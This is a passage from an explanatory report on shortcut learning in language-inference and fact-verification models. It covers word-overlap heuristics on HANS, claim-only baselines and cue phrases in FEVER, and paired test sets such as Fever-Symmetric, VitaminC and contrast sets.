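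Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut fails. In multiple-choice tests, BERT became equally good at examples with and without the overlap shortcut only when the shortcut failed in 90% of the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier successes, in which the HANS-style pairs equaled about 8% of MNLI's training set. But the experiments measure different things. HANS is generated from templates, and its test pairs closely resemble the added training pairs. Equal scores on natural questions are a much stricter target, and perhaps not quite the right one, because questions on which a shortcut fails may be harder for other reasons.

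It is also possible to weaken the attraction without new examples. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first trained a small model on overlap features alone, such as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. Call the probability that it gives the correct label β. A high β means that overlap gives the answer away. They then trained BERT to be less certain about those examples, using these target probabilities:

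new probability of a label = p^(1 − β) / sum of p^(1 − β) over all labels

Here p is the probability that an ordinary BERT model gives the label. If that model gives the three labels 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a β of 0.8 changes the targets to about 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22, while a β of 0 leaves them unchanged. The second model therefore still learns from the easy examples, but training rewards it less for being confident about them. Its average on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and its accuracy on MNLI, the ordinary test, stayed at 84.3%. The improvement on HANS is real, but guessing would score 50% there, so most of the problem remains.

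### Whether large language models still do this

The models in these experiments learned each task from a single dataset, which had its own gaps. Large language models can answer from written instructions and have learned from far more varied text, so they might never have picked up the overlap rule, or might have unlearned it.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models, mostly from 2023, on HANS pairs. They asked the models to answer directly (zero-shot), after seeing three worked examples (few-shot), or after reasoning step by step (chain of thought). The table compares some of their results with McCoy and colleagues' results for BERT. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy in per cent when the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the second is the accuracy when it doesn't.

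| Model and prompt | All words shared | Unbroken run of words | Complete grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot with reasoning | 94 / 100 | 98 / 61 | 96 / 94 |
| Gemini-Pro, zero-shot | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| Gemini-Pro, zero-shot with reasoning | 68 / 95 | 66 / 56 | 75 / 59 |
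| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| Llama 2 70B, few-shot | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot with reasoning | 74 / 70 | 70 / 45 | 72 / 25 |

GPT-4 did not follow the basic overlap rule. It got nearly all the pairs right whether or not the hypothesis followed, which a model that favoured one answer could not do. On the narrower rules, most of its mistakes were still the ones the shortcut predicts. Llama 2, given three worked examples, answered "entailment" for almost every pair, much as BERT had.

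Reasoning before answering helped some models and not others. It raised Llama 2's accuracy on the second kind of overlap pair from 41% to 70%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 94% when the overlap was a grammatical unit but fell from 74% to 61% when it was an unbroken run of words. A model can also repeat the shortcut in its reasoning. For the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" restated the same idea, and concluded that it followed.

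Yuan and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models are also more prone to shortcuts. With a few worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the second kind of overlap pair fell from 75% to 49% to 4% as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Without worked examples, all three sizes scored between 40% and 42%.

GPT-4's accuracy dropped most in a different test. When the researchers added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypothesis, its zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. They attributed this to reliance on negation words, but the added phrase also lowers word overlap and introduces a statement that the premise doesn't mention. A model that answered "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention that statement would be reading too strictly, but not necessarily using a shortcut. One of the other phrases, "and nothing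 comes from nothing", isn't even a logical truth.

There is a good case that the problem has shrunk a great deal. On the pairs that defeated BERT, GPT-4 went from 16% to 100%, with no sign that it was just favoring the opposite answer. The earlier repairs showed that even BERT could use word order once its training data required it, so vastly more text and larger models have probably helped. *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* also puts GPT-4 at the 93rd percentile of test-takers on the reading and writing part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A model that only matched words would struggle with that exam because its wrong options borrow phrases from the passage. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the models available to fact-checkers in 2026 are several generations newer.

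The HANS result is the strongest evidence here, because the test was designed to detect reliance on word overlap. But HANS had been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may have seen examples from it in training. The exam result is weaker evidence, because SQuAD systems also scored close to humans in 2017, shortly before a test that added one sentence to each passage cut their scores in half.

HANS also doesn't test how stored knowledge affects a model's answers, which matters more for language models than it did for BERT. Its sentences concern unnamed senators, doctors and actors, so a model can't have any stored knowledge about them. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) examines this effect and defines attestation bias as a model's excessive reliance on what it has memorized about the statement it has to judge. Given "Kauai has many beaches" as the premise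 and "Kauai belongs to Hawaii" as the hypothesis, a model with this bias would answer "entailment" because the hypothesis is true, although the premise doesn't establish it.

The same paper describes a relative frequency bias, which doesn't need any shared words. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific statements tend to entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". So a model can often guess the direction of entailment from which word is more common. The researchers report that memory and word frequency both change behaviour substantially across three major families of language models. A model could get a perfect score on HANS and still have either bias. The memory bias matters for fact-checking because most claims that reach a fact-checker name real people and places.

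None of these experiments tested a model from 2025 or 2026, or one trained to reason at length before answering. The closest test was prompting GPT-4 to think step by step, which helped on one of the narrower rules and hurt on the other. Training a model to reason may work much better than prompting it to, so these results don't show whether current frontier models still mistake shared words for support.

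## When the verdict can be predicted from the claim alone

A model that reads only the claim, with no evidence and no knowledge of the world, should do no better than guess at the verdict. Researchers check this with a claim-only baseline. They remove the evidence from every example in a dataset, train a model on the claims and verdicts, and test it on new claims. If it does much better than guessing, the claims themselves contain clues to the verdict.

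The idea comes from natural language inference, where researchers hide the premise and have a model predict the label from the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues tried this on SNLI and MNLI. Their hypothesis-only model labeled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label is right for about a third of the pairs in either dataset.

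Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's hypotheses to fit assigned labels. They often used negation to contradict a premise, added a motive to write a neutral hypothesis, and dropped detail to write an entailed one. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The neutral one adds that she is helping to provide for her family, and the entailed one mentions only "at least three people".

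In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues extended the test to ten inference datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. Hypotheses that mentioned sleeping or cats tended to be contradictions, so negation was not the only clue.

### The phrases that give FEVER's verdicts away

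In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues ran the same test on FEVER. They trained BERT on the claims alone, and it predicted the correct verdict for 61.7% of the claims in the development set, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three verdicts. NSMN, the verifier from the leading system in the FEVER competition, reached 69.7% when given the evidence as well.

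The eight-point gap probably understates what the evidence contributes, because the claim-only model, BERT, is stronger than NSMN. When both models were given the evidence and only had to separate supported from refuted claims, BERT scored 86.2% and NSMN 81.8%. But 61.7% is still far too high for a model given no evidence.

To find the wording responsible, Schuster and colleagues took every pair of neighbouring words in the claims and calculated its local mutual information (LMI) with each verdict:

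LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

Here w is a phrase and l is a label. The first factor, p(w, l), is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w in claims labeled l. In the second factor, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in claims labeled l, and p(l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in such claims. The logarithm is zero if the phrase is unrelated to the label, and it grows as the link gets stronger.

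In an invented dataset of 100,000 phrase occurrences, 30,000 are in refuted claims. One phrase occurs 500 times, 400 of them in refuted claims, so its LMI with "refuted" is 0.004 × ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.0039. Another phrase occurs only five times, always in refuted claims, so its LMI is 0.00005 × ln(1 / 0.3), or about 0.00006. The first phrase's LMI is about 65 times as large. Ranking by p(l | w) alone would put the second phrase first, with 100% against 80%, even though a model can use it only a few times and five out of five could easily be a coincidence.

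The drawback is that a very common phrase can have a high LMI even if it is only weakly linked to the "refuted" label. If a third phrase occurred 5,000 times and 35% of those occurrences were in refuted claims, its LMI would be about 0.0027, close to that of the first phrase. So it helps to check what share of each phrase's occurrences are in refuted claims, as well as its rank. Schuster and colleagues report that these ten phrases have the highest LMI for "refuted" in FEVER's training claims. Some short words appear to be missing, so "incapable being" is presumably "incapable of being".

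| Phrase | LMI, in millionths | Share in refuted claims, training | Share in refuted claims, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 82% |
| incapable being | 511 | 89% | 96% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |
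| not have | 352 | 78% | 92% |

Almost all of them are ways of negating a sentence. FEVER's designers anticipated this and discouraged annotators from simply adding "not". Many annotators seem to have written "failed to", "refused to" or "yet to" instead, which a model can learn just as easily. The shares are mostly higher in the development claims, partly because refuted claims make up a third of those but only about a fifth of the training claims.

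The other two verdicts have weaker clues. "At least" goes with supported claims 72% of the time in the training data but 48% in the development data. The top phrase for "not enough information" is "worked with", and only 40% of its training occurrences have that label. Another top phrase for that label, the name Wyatt Earp, never occurs in the development claims. Schuster and colleagues estimate that phrases of this kind could reveal the verdict for about 34% of refuted claims, 33% of supported claims and 16% of "not enough information" claims.

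BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia before it was trained on FEVER, so it might have judged some claims using facts learned there. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained an older claim-only model, InferSent, twice. One version started with GloVe vectors, which represent each word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random vectors and scored 54.1%. The second version had no source of facts beyond the training claims, so most of its 21-point lead over guessing must come from patterns in the claims.

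The other 3.2 points are harder to interpret. GloVe vectors encode some facts, but they also place similar words close together, which would help a model that has learned to use "refused to" as a cue do the same with "declined to". The experiment also doesn't show how much factual information BERT encoded.

### A dataset with fewer clues

FEVER's clues come largely from asking people to turn true sentences into false ones. *FAVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) instead builds 188,000 claims from questions people typed into Google. Its main set, A, uses ambiguous questions. For example, someone who asks when a film was made may mean the filming, in 2000, or the release, in 2001. Matching each reading with its own answer gives two supported claims, and swapping the answers gives two refuted ones. Each reading and each answer appears once in a supported claim and once in a refuted claim, so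 neither predicts the verdict on its own.

A second, larger set, called R, uses ordinary questions. Its refuted claims come from pairing a question with a wrong answer given by a question-answering system.

FaVIQ's top phrases, such as "of the" and "on October", have much lower LMI scores than FEVER's and include no obvious negations. Park and colleagues also trained BART, a language model of BERT's generation, with and without retrieved passages. FaVIQ has only two verdicts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

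| Input to BART | FEVER, two verdicts | FaVIQ, set A | FaVIQ, set R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 79% | 51.3% | 59.4% |
| Claim and passages from dense retrieval | 90% | 64.9% | 74.6% |

The 79% is not comparable with Schuster and colleagues' 61.7%, which is for three verdicts. But it allows a fairer comparison than the one between BERT and NSMN, because both rows use the same model, BART. On FEVER, evidence cuts BART's errors roughly in half.

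On set A, the claim alone hardly helps BART predict the verdict, as expected from how the set was built. Its score of 59.4% on set R suggests that the question-answering system's wrong answers differ recognisably from right ones, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have introduced a bias. Unclear labels do not seem to cause the difficulty, since people with access to a search engine agreed with 95.0% of the labels in a sample of 300.

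FaVIQ's false claims are also more like mistakes that people make than FEVER's are. In a sample of 30 refuted claims from each dataset, 30% of FEVER's contained a negation, such as "Southpaw hasn't been released yet". For another 20%, such as "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch", Park and colleagues could not work out why anyone would believe the claim. In FaVIQ, 60% involved confusion between things that are close but distinct.

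Models trained on FaVIQ did somewhat better than models trained on FEVER on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Without training on Snopes claims, BART scored 68.2% after training on FaVIQ and 61.6% after training on FEVER. The FEVER score is barely better than always giving the majority verdict (60.1%). When BART also trained on Snopes claims, the scores were closer, at 82.2% with FaVIQ and 80.6% with FEVER. The two datasets differ in so many ways that it isn't clear how much of FaVIQ's advantage comes from the missing clues.

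### Claims from fact-checkers and social media

Verdicts on claims collected from real life can also be predictable, even though these claims should be free of the artefacts that come from instructing FEVER's annotators to write false sentences. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes. Their evidence was the ten snippets that Google returned for each claim, excluding results from the site that the claim came from. They trained three kinds of model on the claims alone, on the snippets alone and on both.

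The models were scored with macro-F1, which combines, for each label, the share of the label's claims that the model found and the share of the model's guesses of that label that were right. It then averages the results over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On PolitiFact, BERT scored 0.28 from the claims alone, 0.36 from the snippets alone and 0.29 from both. On Snopes, all three scores were between 0.31 and 0.32.

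The result for snippets alone is surprising because the model is not given the claim it has to classify. As Hansen and colleagues point out, a search could return the same evidence for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". The search results for true and false claims must therefore differ in some way. The results for many false claims may have included debunkings from other sites, since the researchers removed only each claim's site of origin.

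A 2022 follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection*, concluded that the models pick up features in the evidence that are typical of fake news. A claim-only baseline would not detect this because it does not use the evidence.

Hansen and colleagues' broader conclusion, that models using both inputs are not learning to reason, goes further than their results support. On PolitiFact, a random forest, a much simpler model based on word counts, did slightly better with both inputs (0.304) than with the snippets alone (0.299). BERT did worse with both than with the snippets alone, although it could have used only the snippets, and removing them one by one made little difference. It apparently relied on the claim and made little use of the snippets, which were more useful. This looks like a failure of that model's training.

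None of the models performed well, either. About 64% of the Snopes claims are false, so always answering "false" would have been more accurate than any model tested on Snopes.

Usmanova and colleagues (2026) have since run claim-only baselines on four datasets:

- AVeriTeC, with claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated.
- SciFact, with biomedical claims that experts wrote, checked against research abstracts.
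- ClimateCheck, with social-media claims about the climate, checked against 394,269 abstracts.
- ClimateFEVER, with real climate claims, checked against Wikipedia.

The simplest claim-only model gives each word a weight for each verdict and adds up the weights. Its macro-F1 beat random guessing by 26.7 points on ClimateCheck, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER, 13.7 on AVeriTeC and only 6.5 on SciFact. Larger neural models trained on the same claims did hardly any better. On ClimateCheck, the best of them scored 60.7, compared with 59.5 for the simple model. So most of what the models could learn from the claims was in individual words.

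Usmanova and colleagues also gave two Llama 3.1 models the same instructions with and without passages retrieved by BM25. Neither model was trained on the datasets. The table shows the word model's macro-F1 and the Llama models' accuracy as percentages.

| Dataset | Random guessing, macro-F1 | Word model on claims, macro-F1 | Llama 8B, claim only / with passages | Llama 70B, claim only / with passages |
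|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 31.0 / 52.6 | 64.0 / 70.8 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 46.0 / 46.3 | 47.0 / 47.3 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 52.6 / 28.2 | 53.9 / 34.5 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 39.0 / 42.9 | 24.0 / 44.2 |

The passages helped both models on AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER, made no difference on SciFact, and made the models much worse on ClimateCheck. Usmanova and colleagues blame the retriever, which is convincing for SciFact. BM25's top five results included only about 21% of the relevant abstracts. Replacing the retrieved passages with evidence chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 18 to 19 points, so the Llama models were evidently able to use evidence when they had it. A system with a better retriever reached 70.2%.

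BM25 does badly on ClimateCheck because the claims are informal and share few words with scientific abstracts. But replacing the retrieved passages with annotators' evidence raised accuracy by only 14 to 15 points, which would still leave both models below their claim-only scores. The comparison is rough because the retrieved passages in this test came from a slightly different keyword method.

The paper's ClimateCheck figures are also inconsistent. For Llama 70B with passages, the macro-F1 is 32.0 in the main results, but the appendix scores for the three verdicts average about 50, which is higher than the 44.8 the model got without evidence. The figures for Llama 8B also disagree, but the model scores lower with passages in both sets. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the claim that evidence makes the larger model worse on ClimateCheck is doubtful.

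It isn't clear why ClimateCheck's verdicts are so easy to predict from the claims alone. People who deny climate change may use different words from people who worry about it, which would be a real pattern and not an artefact. Near-duplicate claims could also be a cause. Usmanova and colleagues note that the social-media claims often express the same scientific point in different ways, and they removed only exact duplicates. A model could then learn the verdict for one version in training and be tested on another.

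All of these scores also depend on labels that are far from certain. An earlier study reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.334 for ClimateFEVER's evidence labels, on a scale where 0 means two annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. Usmanova and colleagues had two annotators review 40 errors from across the datasets, and both considered 38% of them to be labelling mistakes or debatable. The researchers therefore treat differences below about five points as noise.

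That threshold is a reasonable precaution but not a measurement. The two annotators were language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a kappa of only 0.55, and the paper doesn't mention a person checking the 40 cases. The claim-only gains on AVeriTeC, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER are much too large for noise of this size to explain, but the 6.5-point gain on SciFact is not far above the threshold.

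### Whether such models ignore the evidence

A model that receives both the claim and the evidence can learn to use either the clues in the claim or the evidence. A strong claim-only baseline therefore doesn't show that models trained on the dataset ignore the evidence, since the baseline is a different model that had only the clues to learn from.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger tested what a model does when it sees both the premise and the hypothesis. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on SNLI. It scored 70% from the hypotheses alone and 91% with the premises. They picked 300 test examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a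 desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, and the new one puts her on an ox in the Sahara.

When a premise is rewritten so that the label changes, a model that relies only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong every time. The RoBERTa model given both the premise and the hypothesis, which was not trained on rewritten premises, got 76% to 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. Its average was about 73%, compared with 16% for a word-counting model.

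So RoBERTa was using the premises, despite the clues in its training data. It was less accurate than on ordinary SNLI, perhaps because it still relied somewhat on the clues or because the rewritten pairs are harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign but not proof. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on judging the failures of AI agents, takes the same position.

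One model and two closely related datasets are not much to generalise from. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. The method takes an example that the model has labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaces its premise with one from another example chosen at random. The right answer is now almost always "neutral", so if the model keeps its first answer, it probably wasn't using the premise. The study found that models given both inputs sometimes rely on only one, and that this depends mainly on the dataset.

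Replacing the premise with a random one is better than deleting it, because a trained model may behave oddly when part of its usual input is missing. Elazar and colleagues' test can detect a model that ignores the evidence, but not one that merely matches words. A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so a model that treats word overlap as entailment would change its answer too.

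A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code letter to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. The two letters together gave the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Neither letter reveals anything about the label by itself, so the shortcut is invisible to a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis, but a model that sees both can get every label right without reading either sentence.

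They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, which rose to 74.6% when they also gave it the last noun of the premise. With that noun, BERT solved about 15% of the pairs that had looked too hard for a shortcut. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and BERT correctly changed its label to contradiction when given the word "camera". No person would see a contradiction there, but children near cameras in SNLI's training premises tend to be smiling.

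FaVIQ's near-chance score on set A therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts that match words between the claim and the passages.

The 61.7% result on FEVER shows that the clues exist, but other evidence is needed to show whether verifiers use them. Schuster and colleagues tested this by writing paired claims in which no phrase favours either verdict. Models that had done well on FEVER were much less accurate on these pairs. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, recovered part of the lost accuracy with further training on similar pairs.

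### Language models that may already know the answer

When researchers train a model on a dataset's claims, a high claim-only score mostly reflects patterns in that dataset. A language model that works from instructions has not been deliberately trained on the dataset, so its high score may instead come from information it learned elsewhere about whether the claims are true, or about which kinds of claims tend to be false.

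The results on the four datasets suggest that Llama 70B and the models trained on each dataset's claims rely on different abilities to predict verdicts. On AVeriTeC, Llama 70B scored 64.0% from the claims alone, and the best model trained on the dataset's claims scored 57.5%. On ClimateCheck, the trained model scored 61.8% and Llama 70B scored 53.9%.

A bias toward one verdict can also prevent a model from using its stored knowledge. On ClimateFEVER, Llama 70B answered "refuted" for more than 85% of the claims, although fewer than 20% were false. This presumably explains its claim-only accuracy of 24.0%, which is no better than guessing. Adding evidence raised accuracy by 20 points, but much of that gain may come from correcting the bias.

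Usmanova and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model from Anthropic, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the evidence. The last row shows a variant that could request a second search.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
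| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| Passages from keyword search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Annotators' own evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |
| Passages from up to two searches | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |

Opus got 51 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims right with no evidence and 55 (87.3%) with the annotators' evidence. The claims come from published fact-checks, and Opus's training data may well have included some of those articles, along with their verdicts. Most of the 87.3% could therefore come from memory, so the score alone doesn't show how well Opus judges evidence.

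The keyword-search results, however, show that the retrieved passages affected Opus's answers. If Opus had ignored them, its score would have stayed near 81%, but it gave 27 fewer correct answers with them. On ClimateCheck the differences are only a few claims and may be due to chance.

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. Retrieval probably does explain the low scores, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model responded badly to the passages it was given. If those passages didn't settle a claim, "not enough information" was the correct response to them, but the scoring would still count it as an error whenever the annotators had found better evidence elsewhere. A model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would have scored more than twice as high. The paper doesn't break down the wrong answers, so it's hard to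 say how often a correct "not enough information" was marked wrong.

A benchmark whose verdicts can be predicted from the claims alone can reward a system for ignoring the evidence. Comparing scores with and without evidence can also mislead, because a small gain may mean that the model ignores the evidence, that the evidence was poor, or that the model already knew the answer. Elazar and colleagues found that giving GPT-3, a language model from 2020, more worked examples made it more accurate but less sensitive to part of its input, so a rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model is making better use of what it is given.

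Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won one. A model that relies on wording clues in FEVER would call it false on any date, because claims containing "failed to" are usually refuted in that dataset. A language model whose training ended before the final would call it true on any date. Only a verifier that relies on the retrieved page would change its verdict when Wikipedia changed.

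## Paired tests that separate wording from meaning

After Simona Halep won Wimbledon, an update to one fact on a Wikipedia page reversed the correct verdict on the same claim. Researchers deliberately create pairs of nearly identical inputs like these because they can learn more about what a verifier relies on from comparing its two answers than from its average score.

### Two tests with opposite expectations

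An invariance test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. A sensitivity test changes a fact but keeps most of the wording, and the verdict should change. Let f(c, e) be the verdict a verifier gives to claim c with evidence e, and let c′ be the edited claim. The verifier passes an invariance test if f(c′, e) = f(c, e). If the correct verdict changes from y to y′, the verifier passes a sensitivity test only if f(c, e) = y and f(c′, e) = y′. Either test can edit the evidence instead of the claim.

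The flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes between the two versions, should be 0% on invariance tests and 100% on sensitivity tests. A verifier that always answers "refuted" has a flip rate of 0% on both.

Suppose the evidence is "Viti Levu is the largest island in Fiji" and the claim is "Fiji's largest island is Viti Levu". A crude verifier labels the claim "supported" if at least 80% of the claim's content words appear in the evidence, and "refuted" otherwise.

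| Claim | Content words found in the evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji's largest island is Viti Levu | 5 of 5 | Supported |
| Fiji has no other island as big as Viti Levu | 4 of 5 | Supported |
| Fiji's largest island is Vanua Levu | 4 of 5 | Refuted |

This verifier labels all three claims as supported, so it passes the invariance test but fails the sensitivity test. Raising its threshold to 100% reverses both results, because it then rejects both edited claims. The verifier cannot pass both tests at any threshold, because the two edited claims have the same overlap with the evidence.

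Trained models can also fail in both directions, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, edited the numbers in real claims and gave the verifier the correct evidence each time. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on ordinary claims. It correctly judged 95.8% of true claims after edits that kept the number's value, such as writing 3.5% in words, but only 8.7% after edits that made the claim false. They trained another version on ordinary claims plus claims in which a random number replaced the original. It correctly judged 80.6% of the falsified claims but only 58.9% of those that were still true. This version had learned to reject claims with numbers more than to compare the numbers with the evidence, and it accepted only 18.4% of claims when the edit replaced a number with a range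 that contained it.

### Four pairs from two claims

Schuster and colleagues (2019) built a sensitivity test, Fever-Symmetric, to remove the clues they had found in FEVER's claims. One item takes four steps:

1. Start with a FEVER claim and its evidence. The claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" comes with "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons", which refutes it.
2. Write a claim that this evidence supports: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers."
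3. Write evidence that supports the first claim and refutes the second: "He played for the Giants and no other team."
4. Combine each claim with each evidence sentence.

| | Evidence: 13 seasons for the Lakers | Evidence: the Giants and no other team |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: did not play for the Lakers | Refuted | Supported |
| Claim: played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

Every row and every column contains one "supported" and one "refuted". A model given only the claim has to give the same answer across a row, and a model given only the evidence has to give the same answer down a column, so either one gets exactly half the pairs right. The phrase "did not", a strong clue to "refuted" in FEVER, appears once with each verdict. A model that relies on stored facts about Johnson's career instead of the evidence will get the first column right and the second wrong.

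The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original ones. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. They found typos or small grammatical errors in 2%.

| Model trained on FEVER | FEVER development data, two verdicts | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

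Guessing would score 50%, so the models kept only a small part of their advantage over chance. BERT fell even further than NSMN, although it played no part in selecting the pairs. The drops therefore can't be explained just by Schuster and colleagues' choice of original pairs that NSMN labelled correctly, which could have made the set unusually hard for NSMN. Disputed labels are also far too rare to explain drops of 23 to 28 points.

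### What overlap between claim and evidence gives away

Fever-Symmetric balances the claims and the evidence separately, but word overlap between them can still reveal the verdict. In one item, one claim calls Telemundo an English-language television network and the other calls it a Spanish-language one, and each evidence sentence uses one of those two descriptions. A verifier that answers "supported" only when every content word of the claim appears in the evidence gets all four claim-evidence pairs right.

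The same kind of matching helps systems on FEVER. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports an average word overlap between claim and evidence of 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for claims with not enough information. If these percentages are shares of the claim's words, a supported claim of average length shares about one more word with its evidence than a refuted one does.

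That one-word gap is consistent with the swapped names and relations in many of FEVER's false claims. A model can therefore learn to label a claim "refuted" when one of its words is missing from the evidence. This rule is often right in FEVER, because the missing word is frequently the false part. It fails when a supported claim paraphrases its evidence, or when a false claim rearranges the evidence's words. The averages do not show how accurate the rule would be, because overlap varies among claims with the same label.

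Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, tried to reduce this clue in a much larger dataset, VitaminC. They started with about 200 million revisions of English Wikipedia pages. A classifier selected about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each confirmed edit, annotators wrote two claims where possible. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the reverse. If annotators couldn't write a clear contradiction, they used "not enough information" instead.

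Annotators also had to avoid copying phrases and values from the evidence. One revision updates sales of Toyota's Prius hybrids from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The matching claims are that the Prius sold fewer than 5 million units and that it sold more than 5 million. Neither version of the evidence contains "5 million", so the verifier has to compare quantities.

A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of VitaminC's contrasting cases, so it did not respond to the changed fact in the other 44%. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the share of changed verdicts to 86%, though some of that improvement probably reflects familiarity with this type of example.

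VitaminC's main advantage over Fever-Symmetric is that its evidence is real text by Wikipedia editors rather than invented sentences. (It also has 163,180 extra pairs made from FEVER by the Fever-Symmetric method.) But editors often revise figures that change over time, so the real revisions test some kinds of fact much more than others.

### Scoring the whole group

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend adding small edits of this kind to every new test set. They define a contrast set C(x) around a test example x as a sample of examples x′ for which

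d(x, x′) < ε

d measures how different two examples are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. In practice, experts judge what counts as a small edit, and they usually choose edits that change the correct label. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a statement argues for or against a claim. One statement is that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are meant to eliminate, which is an argument against wearing uniforms at school. If the claim is changed to be about banning uniforms, the same statement argues for it.

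A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets the original and every edited version right. This is much stricter than accuracy. On Fever-Symmetric, a verifier that ignores the evidence has 50% accuracy but zero consistency.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested strong models of the time on them. To check whether the edited questions were harder than the originals, the researchers themselves answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions for four of the datasets. Nobody answered edited questions they had written.

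| Dataset | Model, original / edited | Model, consistency | People, original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 / 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 / 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 / 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 / 90.3 |
| Quoref (who a passage refers to) | 70.5 / 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 / 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 / 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 / 73.0 |

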